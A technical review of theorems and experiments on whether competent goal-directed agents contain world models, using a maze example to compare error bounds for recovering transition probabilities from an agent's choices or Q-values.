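The last row requires the agent to succeed only 1% as often as it could, but even this very lenient requirement rules out an agent that bets as if the probability were 0.5. With 2,100 attempts, the share that leads to A almost never strays far from 70%, and such an agent would sometimes bet on a result 20 standard deviations from the average. Its chance of success would then be far below 1% of the best possible.

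At depth 1 the bound is infinite. Even perfect choices about immediate goals are compatible with any transition probability, so this isn't a weakness of the proof.

### Reading a probability from the first move

To estimate the 0.7, the experimenter starts the agent in room A, where both actions lead to the exit. The agent's first move can then serve purely as an answer. It can achieve the goal in either of two ways:

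- Go left now, then try "left" at the junction 21 times and arrive in A at most $k$ times.
- Go right now, then try "left" at the junction 21 times and arrive in A more than $k$ times.

Each attempt has two sub-goals, one for reaching the junction and going left and one for where this leads. With 21 attempts and the first move, the depth is 2 × 21 + 1 = 43.

The goal has no deadline, and the agent can always get back to the junction eventually, so it can be sure of completing all 21 attempts. Richens and colleagues prove this by imagining an extra action that takes the agent straight back to the junction from anywhere, which would save time but not improve its chance of success. The only uncertainty is therefore where "left" leads on each attempt, so the number of arrivals in A behaves like the number of heads in 21 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

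The experimenter raises $k$ from 0 and watches for the agent's choice to switch. These are the chances around the switch:

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ arrivals | Chance of more than $k$ | Perfect agent's choice | Choice with failure rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 28% | 72% | More than $k$ | More than $k$ |
| 14 | 45% | 55% | More than $k$ | Either |
| 15 | 64% | 36% | At most $k$ | Either |
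| 16 | 80% | 20% | At most $k$ | At most $k$ |

A perfect agent switches at $k = 15$, so the estimate is 15/21, or 0.71. Its switching point is always the median number of arrivals, which is never more than one away from the average. The error is therefore at most 1/21, about 0.05, which is half the general bound. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the less likely option if it is at least half as likely as the other, so it could switch at 14, 15 or 16, giving an estimate between 0.67 and 0.76.

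Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole kernel. The maze has 72 such combinations. The experimenter only needs the agent's first move for each goal, so nobody has to play out the attempts, and a binary search finds each switching point in about five questions. (If the agent also reported its estimated chance of success, there would be no need to search.)

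The theorem is strongest for transitions that are certain or impossible. For "right", which always leads to C, the bound is 0 at any depth above 1, because an agent with a failure rate below 1 never bets on something that can't happen. The theorem is weakest, in relative terms, for rare transitions. Suppose "left" dropped the agent through a trapdoor once in a thousand attempts. There is a 98% chance that this never happens in 21 attempts, so the agent would choose "at most 0" straight away, and the estimate would be 0. An agent can therefore be perfect at every goal of depth 43 without knowing that the trapdoor exists.

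### Does this work for agents that fail some goals completely?

The theorem requires the bound on the failure rate to hold for every goal, but a real agent may do well at most goals and fail others completely. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states, 5 actions and at most 5 possible outcomes per action. They trained 10 agents on each amount of data, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions. At every depth and with every amount of data, the agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them.

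The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities fairly accurately. These are the average errors for some of the settings:

| Steps of training data | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

They also measured the greatest goal depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%. The average error in the estimated kernel fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that depth, as the theorem's bound does. When the depth was four times as great, the error was about half as large.

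However, the experimenters had given every agent an explicit model. The agents estimated transition probabilities from their data and used them to calculate which option was more likely to succeed. The recovery procedure had no access to these estimates, so the experiment shows that choices can reveal a model. It doesn't test whether agents that aren't given an explicit model still contain a model.

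The agents' own errors probably explain why asking about deeper goals soon stopped helping. With 500 steps of data, an agent had tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action only five times on average. Its estimates must have been poor, and the procedure can't recover probabilities that the agent never learned.

### Random choices and simpler goals

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes extends the theorem to stochastic agents, which choose each action with some probability. Their failure rate must be below 0.5, because an agent can have a failure rate of at most 0.5 without knowing anything about the environment. It can toss a coin to choose between "at most $k$" and "more than $k$", and it will be right half the time because one of the two always happens.

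Below this limit, the experimenter looks for the value of $k$ at which the agent's more frequent choice changes. The guarantee is weaker than for deterministic agents. For the 0.7 transition at depth 43, with no failures, the bound is 0.19 instead of 0.10.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. "At most 14 of 21" accepts a long list of sequences of successes and failures, and the two options together cover all $2^{21}$ sequences, about 2.1 million. Cifuentes replaces them with a choice between two sequences: $r$ successes in a row or $s$ failures in a row. A perfect agent prefers the successes if $p^r > (1-p)^s$. With $p = 0.7$, 33 successes in a row are more likely than 10 failures in a row, but 34 are less likely. If the agent switches from the successes to the 10 failures when $r$ rises from 33 to 34, $p$ must lie between 0.697 and 0.701.

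With these goals, the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, which is faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ of Theorem 1's general bound. (When the failure rate is small, Richens and colleagues also prove a faster rate, $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$.)

This simplicity has a practical drawback. Both of those runs happen less than once in 100,000 tries, so an agent could be perfect at this goal and almost never achieve it. Confirming the agent's competence by watching it succeed would take an enormous number of tries. The goals in the original theorem don't have this problem, since one of the two options always has at least a 50% chance.

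Cifuentes also proves that the theorem holds when the agent can't fully observe the state. It applies even to a blindfolded agent in the maze, because only the first move requires any knowledge, and for that move the agent only needs to know how often "left" leads to A. After that, it can act at random. It will eventually reach the junction and go left 21 times, and it may achieve its goal without realising it.

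The result depends on the goals having no deadline and referring to the real state of the maze rather than to the agent's observations. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if slower success counted for less.

### Competence on average

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) replaces the requirement that the agent do well at every goal with a limit on its average normalised regret over all transitions and all values of $k$. This covers agents that fail some goals completely, as those in the experiment by Richens and colleagues did. The agents can also be stochastic.

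The proof treats each goal as a bet. If the better option has probability $\tfrac12 + m$ and the agent picks the worse one with probability $w$, its normalised regret is

$$w \times \frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

For example, "more than 13" is right 72% of the time, so $m = 0.22$. An agent that picks "at most 13" one time in ten has a regret of about 0.06. Mistakes about close bets add very little regret, but an agent with low regret rarely gets clear ones wrong. The experimenter can therefore estimate a transition probability by adding up how often the agent picks "more than $k$" across all values of $k$.

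With $N$ attempts per goal and an average regret of $\bar\delta$, Nayebi proves that the average error is at most

$$\frac{1.73}{\sqrt{N}} + 1.5\,\bar\delta$$

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. (The constants depend on where one draws the line between close and clear bets; these are for $m = 0.25$.) With 2,100 attempts and an average regret of 0.04, the two main terms add up to about 0.10. Longer goals shrink the first term but not the second, because an agent can have a low average regret and still be badly wrong about a few transitions.

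### When the agent can't see everything

Unlike Cifuentes, Nayebi tests agents that can't observe the whole state by giving them goals that are bets on what they will observe after a given sequence of actions, not on the real state.

Suppose rooms A and C look identical, and the agent has to bet on whether its next move will lead to the exit. The move leads there from A but not from C. To bet correctly, the agent has to remember which way it turned at the junction. An agent whose memory is the same in both rooms must bet the same way in both, so it loses half its bets if it faces the two rooms equally often. Nayebi proves more generally that if two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets, an agent with low regret has to distinguish them in its memory. Such an agent must therefore have a predictive memory, one that retains whatever parts of the past it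 needs to predict its observations.

The hidden dynamics can still be unknown. Suppose A and B also look identical. Both lead to the exit, so no sequence of observations depends on how often "left" leads to B. An agent could win as many bets as possible with a model that gives B a probability of 0.5, or with a model that treats A and B as one room. More generally, different hidden environments can produce the same observations, so no bet on observations can tell them apart.

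Even the agent's predictions are hard to recover from simple bets, because the best choice shows only whether an observation is more likely than not. A probability of 0.7 leads to the same choice as 0.9. Nayebi solves this by letting the agent choose between betting on the observation and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The experimenter varies that chance and notes where the agent switches. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that has no regret, the root-mean-square error of the recovered predictions is at most 0.05.

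The lottery serves the same purpose as the reward $c$ in the junction tasks, but avoids their ambiguity because it is separate from the environment.

### Are these goals anything like ordinary tasks?

According to value equivalence, an agent can plan perfectly with a model that gets many transitions wrong. This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem's goals are chosen to make every transition matter.

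When the agent tries "left" while pursuing one of these goals, its chance of success can depend on whether it arrives in A, so the goal's value function gives A and B different values. The state must also include the number of arrivals so far, because the chance of success depends on that too. The full set contains similar goals for all six locations and both actions. Under Grimm and colleagues' dimension bound, six independent functions and two independent policies leave no free values, so only the true kernel remains.

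Depth alone doesn't pin down the whole transition model, since even leaving the maze 1,000 times in a row doesn't depend on the odds of A against B. Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that an agent can't be trained to generalise to long-horizon tasks without learning a world model. This follows only if those tasks include bets like the ones in the proof, or others that depend on the same probabilities.

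Harwood, Faustino and Altair write in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that the class of goals "feels unnatural" and point out that expressing it requires linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on sequences of events. They therefore prefer to study an agent that maximises a single ordinary reward.

The original choice of tasks has some justification. Richens and colleagues note that researchers often use linear temporal logic to specify tasks, and that some trained agents can follow new instructions written in it. Some everyday decisions have a similar structure. The maintenance robot has to weigh the chance of a successful repair against the chance of finding an engineer, and a technician packing spare parts for 21 repairs has to judge how many will be needed. But each of these decisions reveals only a rough comparison about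 something that matters for the job. Few jobs would require an agent to make such judgements about every possible result of every action in every state.

The criticism is also right that these goals are close to direct questions about probabilities. Asking an agent to choose between "at most 14 of 21" and "more than 14" is much like asking whether the probability is above or below about 0.7. An agent that answers all such questions correctly unsurprisingly has information about the probabilities. The theorem shows that the agent's choices are enough to extract this information, and how much failure the inference can tolerate. It applies to an agent only if the agent is good at these particular goals, which success at ordinary tasks doesn't establish.

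Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof uses only a small subset of the goals in the theorem, and they expect that other sets of tasks would also work. They suggest looking for simple tasks that would be enough to show that an agent has learned a world model. If ordinary work included such a set, we could use the theorem to conclude much more about real agents.

### Does the agent have the model?

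An older result, Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970), was also meant to derive a model from successful behaviour. It states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby actually proved that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of its environment must have a deterministic policy. The policy then counts as the "model". By this standard, the rule "always go left" is a model of a maze, although it is the same in every room and provides no predictions. The theorem of Richens and colleagues sets a much stricter standard for a model, because it recovers the actual transition probabilities.

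Richens and colleagues recover the transition probabilities from the agent's policy. This does not show how the agent stores them or, as the researchers acknowledge, whether it plans with them. The proceedings version of their paper is titled *General agents need world models* (2025). The other version has "contain" instead of "need", which is closer to what they prove.

An agent that only looked up its actions would normally need an impossibly large table, but a much smaller one is enough if the experimenter tests only the goals in the proof. For the maze at depth 43, there are 72 transitions and 21 informative values of $k$, which makes 1,512 goals. A table with one entry per goal, either "left" or "right", would give the agent its first move for each. If it also had a short list of routes between rooms, it could pursue every goal perfectly.

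However, the obvious way to shorten this table is to store only the switching point for each transition. That leaves 72 numbers, each an estimate of a transition probability to within about 1/21. An agent that stores these numbers does represent the dynamics in a usable form, even if it uses them only to place bets. So any reason to think that an agent has compressed its policy makes it more plausible that it has a model in the stronger sense, but its choices on these goals don't show whether the policy is compressed.

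Even a complete and accurate kernel can leave open what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose that "right" also led to A 70% of the time and to B 30% of the time, and that an agent goes left and arrives in B. The kernel gives the odds for each action separately, so it doesn't determine whether going right on that occasion would have led to A instead. Nayebi proves that, in general, such counterfactuals can't be recovered even from an agent that is perfect at all the goals.

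The recovery procedure also produces estimates for incompetent agents. If "left" always stands for "at most $k$", the procedure gives an estimate of 0 for every transition when an agent goes left whatever its goal. The estimates are tied to the real environment only through the agent's competence. Measuring that competence requires comparing the agent with the best possible one, which is easy in a maze the experimenter built but much harder in an environment with unknown dynamics.

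Richens and colleagues describe an alternative assumption, that the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. For the fifty-fifty agent, the switch would come at 10 or 11, giving an estimate of about 0.5. But as they point out, this assumes that the agent has a world model. The procedure therefore can't be evidence that the model exists.

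The estimate for each transition depends only on goals about that transition, so an agent that is competent at only some of the goals could still reveal part of the kernel. Real agents may be closer to this case. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) suggests that they may need high accuracy only for the transitions that determine whether they succeed.

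## What follows when an agent is competent at only some tasks?

Suppose an agent in the maze has gone left at the junction thousands of times but hardly ever right. It would probably do well at bets about "left" and badly at bets about "right". The theorem assumes competence at every goal, so it guarantees nothing about this agent, even for "left". That seems too pessimistic, because bets about "left" don't depend on what "right" does.

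In *World Models in Pieces*, Yikai Lu and colleagues turn this idea into a test that examines one transition at a time. They also argue that agents in large environments are normally better at some tasks than others, and that no imperfect agent can be reliable at every goal.

The argument starts from a goal that the agent achieves less than 90% as often as the best possible agent would. A longer goal is then to achieve the same thing $N$ times, returning to the starting state in between. If the agent approaches every round in the same way, its success relative to the best possible agent falls below $0.9^N$, which is 35% for 10 rounds and less than 10% for 22. For a shortfall of $\gamma$, the limit is $(1-\gamma)^N$, which drops below any positive threshold as $N$ grows. So the agent can't stay within any fixed failure rate below 1 on goals of unlimited depth.

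This result weakens the earlier theorem less than it might seem, because the result is proved only for deterministic Markovian agents, whose actions depend on the current state and the goal but not on what has happened so far. Such an agent can't go left on one visit to the junction and right on the next, so it fails completely at a goal of depth 2. An agent with memory can do this, and it might also handle the long goal differently from the short one. The theorem of Richens and colleagues also requires competence only up to a fixed depth. A better reason to expect uneven competence is that all the agents they trained failed some goals completely.

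### Testing one transition

Lu and colleagues use goals whose best possible chance of success depends on a single transition probability. For example, the best chance of achieving "Go left at the junction 21 times and arrive in A exactly 15 times" depends only on the probability that going left leads to A, because the agent can always get back to the junction. They exclude goals such as "Arrive in A after going left, or in C after going right", whose best chance depends on two transition probabilities.

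To test the transition from the junction to A, the experimenter again starts the agent in a room where both actions lead to the exit, and offers it two ways to achieve a goal:

- Go left now, then try "left" at the junction 21 times and arrive in A exactly $r$ times.
- Go right now, then try "left" at the junction 21 times and arrive in A exactly $r+1$ times.

| $r$ | Chance of exactly $r$ | Chance of exactly $r+1$ | Perfect agent's choice | Choice with failure rate 0.1 |
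|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 12.9% | 17.2% | $r+1$ | $r+1$ |
| 14 | 17.2% | 18.8% | $r+1$ | Either |
| 15 | 18.8% | 16.4% | $r$ | $r$ |
| 16 | 16.4% | 11.3% | $r$ | $r$ |

With $n$ attempts and a true probability $p$, a perfect agent prefers $r+1$ arrivals when $p$ is greater than $(r+1)/(n+1)$. These thresholds are evenly spaced, and the estimate is the midpoint of the two thresholds on either side of the switch. Here $n = 21$ and the switch comes at $r = 15$, so the estimate is 15.5/22, or 0.705.

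Each choice also limits what $p$ could be, if the agent's failure rate is at most $\delta$:

$$\text{exactly } r: \; p \le \frac{r+1}{n+1-\delta(n-r)} \qquad\quad \text{exactly } r+1: \; p \ge \frac{(1-\delta)(r+1)}{n+1-\delta(r+1)}$$

For an agent that switches at 15, with $\delta = 0.1$, these limits are 0.659 and 0.748. The procedure then checks whether the true probability lies between them. The true probability is 0.7, so the transition passes and the agent gets a certificate for it. The fifty-fifty agent switches at 10 or 11, so its upper limit is at most 0.571 and it fails.

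For transitions that pass, with $\delta$ below 0.5, Lu and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \;\le\; \frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p)$$

In the theorem's statement, $n$ is the goal depth, but in the proof $n$ is the number of attempts and the depth is $2n+1$. For $p = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.1$, setting $n = 43$ gives about 0.04, which is the bound for 43 attempts. Goals of depth 43 allow only 21 attempts, for which the bound is 0.055.

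| Attempts | Goal depth | Bound of Lu and colleagues | General bound of Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 43 | 0.055 | 0.105 |
| 43 | 87 | 0.040 | 0.074 |
| 2,100 | 4,201 | 0.027 | 0.011 |

The newer bound is tighter at moderate depths, but the older one is tighter beyond about 290 attempts. This is because the chances of $r$ and $r+1$ arrivals are always close for some $r$ near the average, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 can confuse them however many attempts there are. But "at most $k$" and "more than $k$" become easier to tell apart as the number of attempts grows.

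### Does the test discover anything?

The procedure takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can check an agent against dynamics the experimenter already knows but can't discover unknown dynamics.

Lu and colleagues reply that the true value is only an external reference, which could come from a simulator, logged data or targeted measurements, and that the estimate itself comes from the agent's choices alone. That is correct for the 0.705 above. But the fifty-fifty agent's choices also yield an estimate, of about 0.5, and we can tell that this estimate is wrong about the maze only by comparing it with the true value.

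Procedures that take only the policy as input, such as those of Richens and colleagues and of *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, avoid this step by assuming that the agent is competent. An experimenter who checked that assumption by watching the agent would soon learn the dynamics anyway. In a hundred runs of 21 attempts, the agent uses "left" 2,100 times, which is enough to estimate the probability of A with a standard error of 0.01, whatever the agent bets on.

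The test can therefore still assess the agent despite the objection, since an examiner also needs to know the answers. But it can't be used where nobody has measured the dynamics well. If the reference came from 100 attempts, its standard error would be 0.046, about half the width of the interval from 0.659 to 0.748.

A separate version of the procedure handles transitions that are certain or impossible, and it is much weaker. It uses bets on "at most $r$" against "more than $r$" arrivals, and if a transition passes, the procedure returns the true value that the experimenter supplied as its estimate. A first move that matches the transition's own action counts as a bet on "at most $r$". An agent that goes left whatever its goal therefore passes for 35 of the maze's 72 transitions: the 29 impossible ones under "left" and the 6 certain ones under "right".

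Both versions also check only the agent's first move. An agent that made all the right bets but then got stuck in a loop and never completed an attempt would still pass. Passing shows only that the agent's choices between bets fit the known probability, although the plain-language summary of *World Models in Pieces* describes the method as identifying what an agent "truly understands".

### Which transitions passed in the experiments?

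Lu and colleagues trained ten agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, each agent had an explicit model, here estimated from 4,000 random steps, and planned with it. The researchers tested 100 transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. These are some of the pass rates:

| Failure rate allowed | 25 attempts | 100 attempts | 400 attempts |
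|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.0% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| 0.05 | 35.7% | 18.0% | 13.0% |
| 0.15 | 53.5% | 40.2% | 35.0% |

A transition passes only if the true probability is close to the agent's estimate, so the transitions that passed were certain to have smaller errors than those that didn't. The smaller errors are therefore not evidence that the method works, although Lu and colleagues take them as confirmation.

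Luck may explain most of the passes. The agents had about 40 samples for each combination of state and action, so their estimate of a probability of 0.2 would have a standard error of about 0.06. Such an estimate would be close enough to the true value to pass the strictest test about 26%, 8% and 4% of the time, almost exactly the rates in the first row. A pass still correctly identifies an accurate estimate, but it doesn't show that the agent had learned that transition more thoroughly than the others.

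The researchers also compared the two error bounds. At 100 attempts and a failure rate of 0.01, their new bound exceeded the actual error by 0.0035 on average, and the older bound exceeded it by 0.053. However, they seem to have used a depth of 100 in the older formula, when the goals have depth 201. At depth 201, the older bound is at most 0.0503. The comparison therefore exaggerates the difference, though the new bound is still several times tighter in this setting.

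A further test used an Atari-based environment with 100 states. At a failure rate of 0.01, the average error rose from 0.028 at $n = 10$ to 0.053 at $n = 100$. The theorem's upper bound at $n = 100$ is 0.008, so these can't be the errors of transitions that passed the procedure as described. Lu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

Lu and colleagues' most practical experiment used a maze of 625 cells. They put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the behavioural test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent reached the key and the door by near-optimal routes, but on the way to the pen and paper it repeatedly walked into walls and got stuck in loops. This illustrates why the accuracy of particular transitions matters. But the experiment involved only one pair of tasks, the locations were chosen according to the test results, and the paper gives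 no success rates.

### Explaining the agent without describing the world

When an agent does badly on some transitions, we could instead look for a model that makes its behaviour look sensible. Lu and colleagues prove that such a model must be wrong about the world. Suppose that on every goal in some set, the agent's failure rate is above $\gamma$, but in the fitted model the same policy has a failure rate of at most $\delta$, which is lower. Then for at least one state and action, the fitted probabilities of the next state differ from the true ones by more than

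$$\frac{(\gamma-\delta)\,P^*}{(2-\delta)\,n}$$

where $P^*$ is the best possible chance of achieving a goal in the set. The proof uses the fact that if every one-step prediction is off by at most $\Delta$, the predicted chance of success over $n$ steps is off by at most $n\Delta$. A model very close to reality therefore can't turn clear failure into success.

For example, the fifty-fifty agent bets on "at most 11" arrivals in A out of 21, which is right only 7% of the time. This would be the better bet if "left" led to A half the time. A model with that probability fully explains the agent's choice but is wrong about the maze by 0.2. Any model that makes the choice optimal must put the probability of reaching A below about 0.55, so it must be wrong by at least 0.15. The formula guarantees only that the error is at least 0.01 in this case, so it is a poor guide to how wrong a fitted model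 is. The proof also assumes that a fitting model exists, without constructing one for every case.

The fitted model may describe what an agent believes, as it does here, but an agent with an accurate model and a faulty planner could make the same choice. Lu and colleagues therefore make no claim about transitions that fail their test.

### Competence at the actions an agent can use

A robot's knowledge may be easier to divide by action than by transition. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) does this using affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the actions an environment makes possible. Each action in the paper is a whole manoeuvre, such as picking up an orange block and putting it down at a given spot.

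Each action has an intent, which is the result it is supposed to have, expressed as a probability distribution over the paths that the action might produce. A state affords an action if the real distribution is within a chosen distance $\zeta$ of the intended one. For example, a state affords picking up a block if the robot's hand is next to the block, but not if the hand is across the room. In the maze, if the intent of "left" is to reach A or B, the junction affords it even if $\zeta$ is 0. If the intent is to reach A, the action succeeds only 70% of the time, so the junction affords it only if $\zeta$ is at least 0.3.

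Some intents don't depend on the task. A robot can pick up an uncovered block whether its job is to build a tower or clear the table, but stacking a red block on a blue one is useful only for certain jobs. Khetarpal and colleagues focus on affordances that hold with high probability across a distribution of tasks.

Their theorem concerns a deterministic agent whose chance of success falls more than $\zeta$ below the best possible with probability at most $\delta$, for a randomly drawn task. It uses the same bets as Richens and colleagues, "at most $k$" against "more than $k$", but only about afforded actions. Such an agent may get the odd bet wrong, so its choices can flip back and forth as $k$ rises. The method picks the switching point that disagrees with the fewest choices. With $n$ attempts per bet, the estimates satisfy

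$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \phi + \epsilon\big) \le \frac{\rho^{\,n\epsilon}}{1-\rho}, \qquad \phi = \frac12\sqrt{\frac{1+\zeta}{n(1-\zeta)}}, \quad \rho = 2\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

The typical size of the error is $\phi$, and $\epsilon$ is a margin on top of it. With 100 attempts, $\phi$ grows with $\zeta$ as follows:

| $\zeta$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\phi$ | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.087 | 0.218 | 0.705 |

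Khetarpal and colleagues describe a $\zeta$ close to 1 as a misspecified intent. In the theorem, they measure the distance between intended and actual results by how far the agent's chance of success falls short. If that shortfall can be almost total, even a bet with almost no chance of success is acceptable, so the agent's choices reveal very little.

The bound also weakens quickly as $\delta$ increases. With 100 attempts and $\delta = 0.1$, the chance that the error exceeds $\phi$ by 0.1 or more is at most 1.5%. With $\delta = 0.3$, the bound is about 5, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

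The theorem assumes that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent. This is reasonable for random slips but not for errors that come from a wrong model. With 1,000 attempts, the fifty-fifty agent switches at about $k = 500$, when it should switch at about 700. If $\zeta = 0.5$, it falls too far short on about 19% of the bets about this transition. Setting $\delta$ to 0.2 would cover that, and the formula would then put the probability of an error of 0.2 below one in $10^{15}$. Yet this agent's error is 0.2. The formula doesn't apply to it because its failures all have the same cause and fall on neighbouring values of $k$. Nayebi's result for average competence doesn't assume independence, but its error bound includes a term that remains however long the goals are.

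### Searching with a partial model

Khetarpal and colleagues also show why an agent might benefit from considering only some actions. If one particular sequence of 5 actions solves a task and there are 20 actions to choose from, random search needs $20^5$, or 3.2 million, tries on average. With only 4 candidate actions it needs 1,024, but it never succeeds if the task requires an action that isn't among them. They therefore let the search pick other actions some of the time, and adapt how often it does so. For sequences of length $L$, this takes at most $e(2L+3)$ times as many tries as the best fixed rate. That factor is about 35 for 5 actions, so the search would need fewer than 40,000 tries when the 4 candidates include every required action.

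Their experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together. A language model predicted the result of each action, and a search procedure used these predictions to plan, with a budget of four simulations. In the partial-model condition, the language model first listed the actions that the current state afforded, guided by rules in the prompt such as that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it. These are the averages over four runs with three blocks:

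| Actions considered | Simulations to find a reward | Calls to the language model | Steps to complete the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | More than 4 | 40 | More than 10 |
| Those the language model listed | 2.75 | 43 | 5 |
| Those a program correctly listed | 2.5 | 16 | 2 |

With seven blocks, the average score in the simulator was 0.21 for the partial model and −0.84 for the full one, with standard deviations of 0.62 and 0.11. Four runs are too few to measure the partial model's advantage precisely.

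These experiments test whether partial models help with search, but they don't test the theorem, because nobody tried to recover a model from the robot's choices. They are also another example of a misleading failure. The same language model predicted the results of actions in the first two conditions, but only the robot with a shorter list of actions completed the three-block task. An experimenter who saw only the first condition might have blamed the failure on the model's predictions.

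### What can an experimenter report?

When competence is uneven, the experimenter can report a list of the transitions or actions that they tested, with an error bound for each. For an accurate agent in the maze, after tests with 21 attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, part of the list might look like this:

| Transition | Estimate from the agent's choices | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| "Left" from J to A | 0.705 | 0.055 |
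| "Left" from J to B | 0.295 | 0.055 |
| "Right" from J to C | None, but the agent's bets fit the known value of 1 | None given |
| "Left" from C to D | Not tested | No claim |

The list should also include the source of the reference probabilities or, if the experimenter assumed competence instead, the tasks that assumption covers. With the affordance theorem, the entries are actions, and each bound holds only with a certain probability.

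Lu and colleagues suggest building longer plans from transitions that have passed testing, but small errors can still add up. If a plan has ten steps and the probability at each step could be off by 0.055, the predicted chance of success could be off by as much as 0.55. An agent with a certificate for every step may therefore still need a test of the whole plan.

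## What do an agent's value estimates and internal activations add?

An agent's value estimates can reveal an error that doesn't show in its choices, as they would for the fifty-fifty agent at the junction. Many agents calculate a Q-value for every action before they choose, so an experimenter with access to the network can read these estimates directly.

If an agent gets a reward of 1 for entering a particular location, and only the immediate reward counts, the Q-value of an action is the agent's estimate of the probability that the action leads there. When later rewards also count, a single Q-value reflects both the next state and everything that follows it. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate the two.

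### Solving for the transition probabilities

The method requires the agent's Q-values and policy for several tasks, the discount factor, and the reward in each task, which here depends on the state that the agent arrives in. For a task $g$, the worth of arriving in state $s'$ is

$$M_g(s') = r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')$$

where $V_g(s')$ is the average of the agent's Q-values in $s'$, weighted by how likely its policy is to pick each action. The Q-value of an action is the average worth of the states it might lead to:

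$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, M_g(s')$$

The experimenter knows everything in this equation except the transition probabilities, which appear linearly. Each task gives one such equation, and together they form the matrix equation $M\,p(s,a) = Q(s,a)$, where $M$ has a row for each task and a column for each possible next state.

For an agent that always goes left, with a discount factor of 0.9, two of the rows for the maze are:

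| Task | J | A | B | C | D | E | Q-value of "left" at J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for reaching the exit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Reward for entering B | 0.27 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The exit task can't distinguish A, B and D, because each is worth 0.9, but the task for B can. If the experimenter already knows that "left" leads only to A or B, the Q-value of 0.3 directly gives the probability of reaching B.

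Letcher and colleagues call their general method P-learning. Q-learning adjusts value estimates until they fit the environment, and P-learning adjusts a model of the environment until it fits the value estimates. It starts from a guess $p_0$ and repeats the update

$$p_{n+1} = p_n - \alpha\, M^\top \big( M p_n - Q \big)$$

for each state and action. Here $M p_n$ contains the Q-values that the current guess implies, so the bracket contains the errors in those Q-values. Multiplying by $M^\top$ turns the errors into corrections to the probabilities, and $\alpha$ sets the step size.

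Suppose the experimenter considers only A and B as results of "left", starts with a probability of 0.5 for each, and sets $\alpha$ to 0.5. This guess implies the correct Q-value of 0.9 in the exit task, but 0.5 instead of 0.3 in the task for B. The first update lowers the probability of B to 0.4 and leaves A at 0.5. The two now sum to less than 1, so the implied Q-value in the exit task is too low, and the next updates raise the probability of A. After 20 updates, the guess is 0.695 for A and 0.303 for B.

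With the exit task alone, the first guess already has no error and never changes. A guess that "left" always leads to A would never change either. Letcher and colleagues prove that, with a small enough step size, the updates converge to

$$p_\infty = M^+ Q + (I - M^+ M)\, p_0$$

where $M^+$ is the pseudo-inverse of $M$, a generalisation of the inverse to matrices that may not have one. The part that depends on $p_0$ is whatever the tasks leave undetermined. It vanishes when the columns of $M$ are linearly independent, and if the Q-values are also exact, the result is the true kernel.

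In large or continuous environments, a neural network replaces the table of probabilities. Training it requires no further interaction with the environment, because the updates use only the agent's Q-values, its policy and the known rewards.

### How many rewards are enough?

The number of tasks depends on how many next states an action can have:

| Environment | Number of generic rewards that is enough |
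|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1 |
| At most $N$ possible next states per action, and the experimenter knows which | $N-1$ |
| At most $N$ possible next states per action, but the experimenter doesn't know which | $2N-1$ |
| Any finite environment | The number of states |

"Generic" means the result holds for almost every choice of rewards, so rewards drawn at random from a continuous range work with probability 1. In the maze, each action has at most two possible next states, so three random reward functions are enough to recover the kernel.

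One reward is enough in a deterministic environment because the experimenter only has to find the state whose value is consistent with the Q-value. *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (Adamczyk, 2025) had already shown that this works if every state has a different value. With a discount factor of 0.9, the method still finds every next state if the errors in the values are less than about 24% of the smallest gap between two states' values.

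Letcher and colleagues note that almost every reward function gives different states different values, but ordinary rewards are often exceptions. If an agent earns a reward only at its goal, all states at the same distance from the goal have the same value, as A, B and D do in the exit task. Adding a little random noise to the reward for each state breaks these ties.

In a stochastic environment, the experimenter generally needs rewards that span the state space, because matching single states isn't enough. Rewards span the state space if every reward function is a weighted sum of them, as is the case with one task for each location. Even then, the method can fail in special cases. Letcher and colleagues construct an environment with three states and three tasks in which it fails only when the discount factor is exactly $1/\sqrt{2}$.

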